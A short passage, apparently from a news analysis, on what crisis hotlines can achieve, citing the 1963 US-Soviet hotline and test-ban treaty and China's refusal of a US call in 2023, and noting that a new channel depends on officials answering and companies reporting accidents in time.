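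A hotline can lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, although they had been negotiating about tests for years and had come close to war over Cuba the previous autumn. But officials can refuse a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The new channel will depend on officials answering, and on companies telling their governments about an accident soon enough for a call to be useful.
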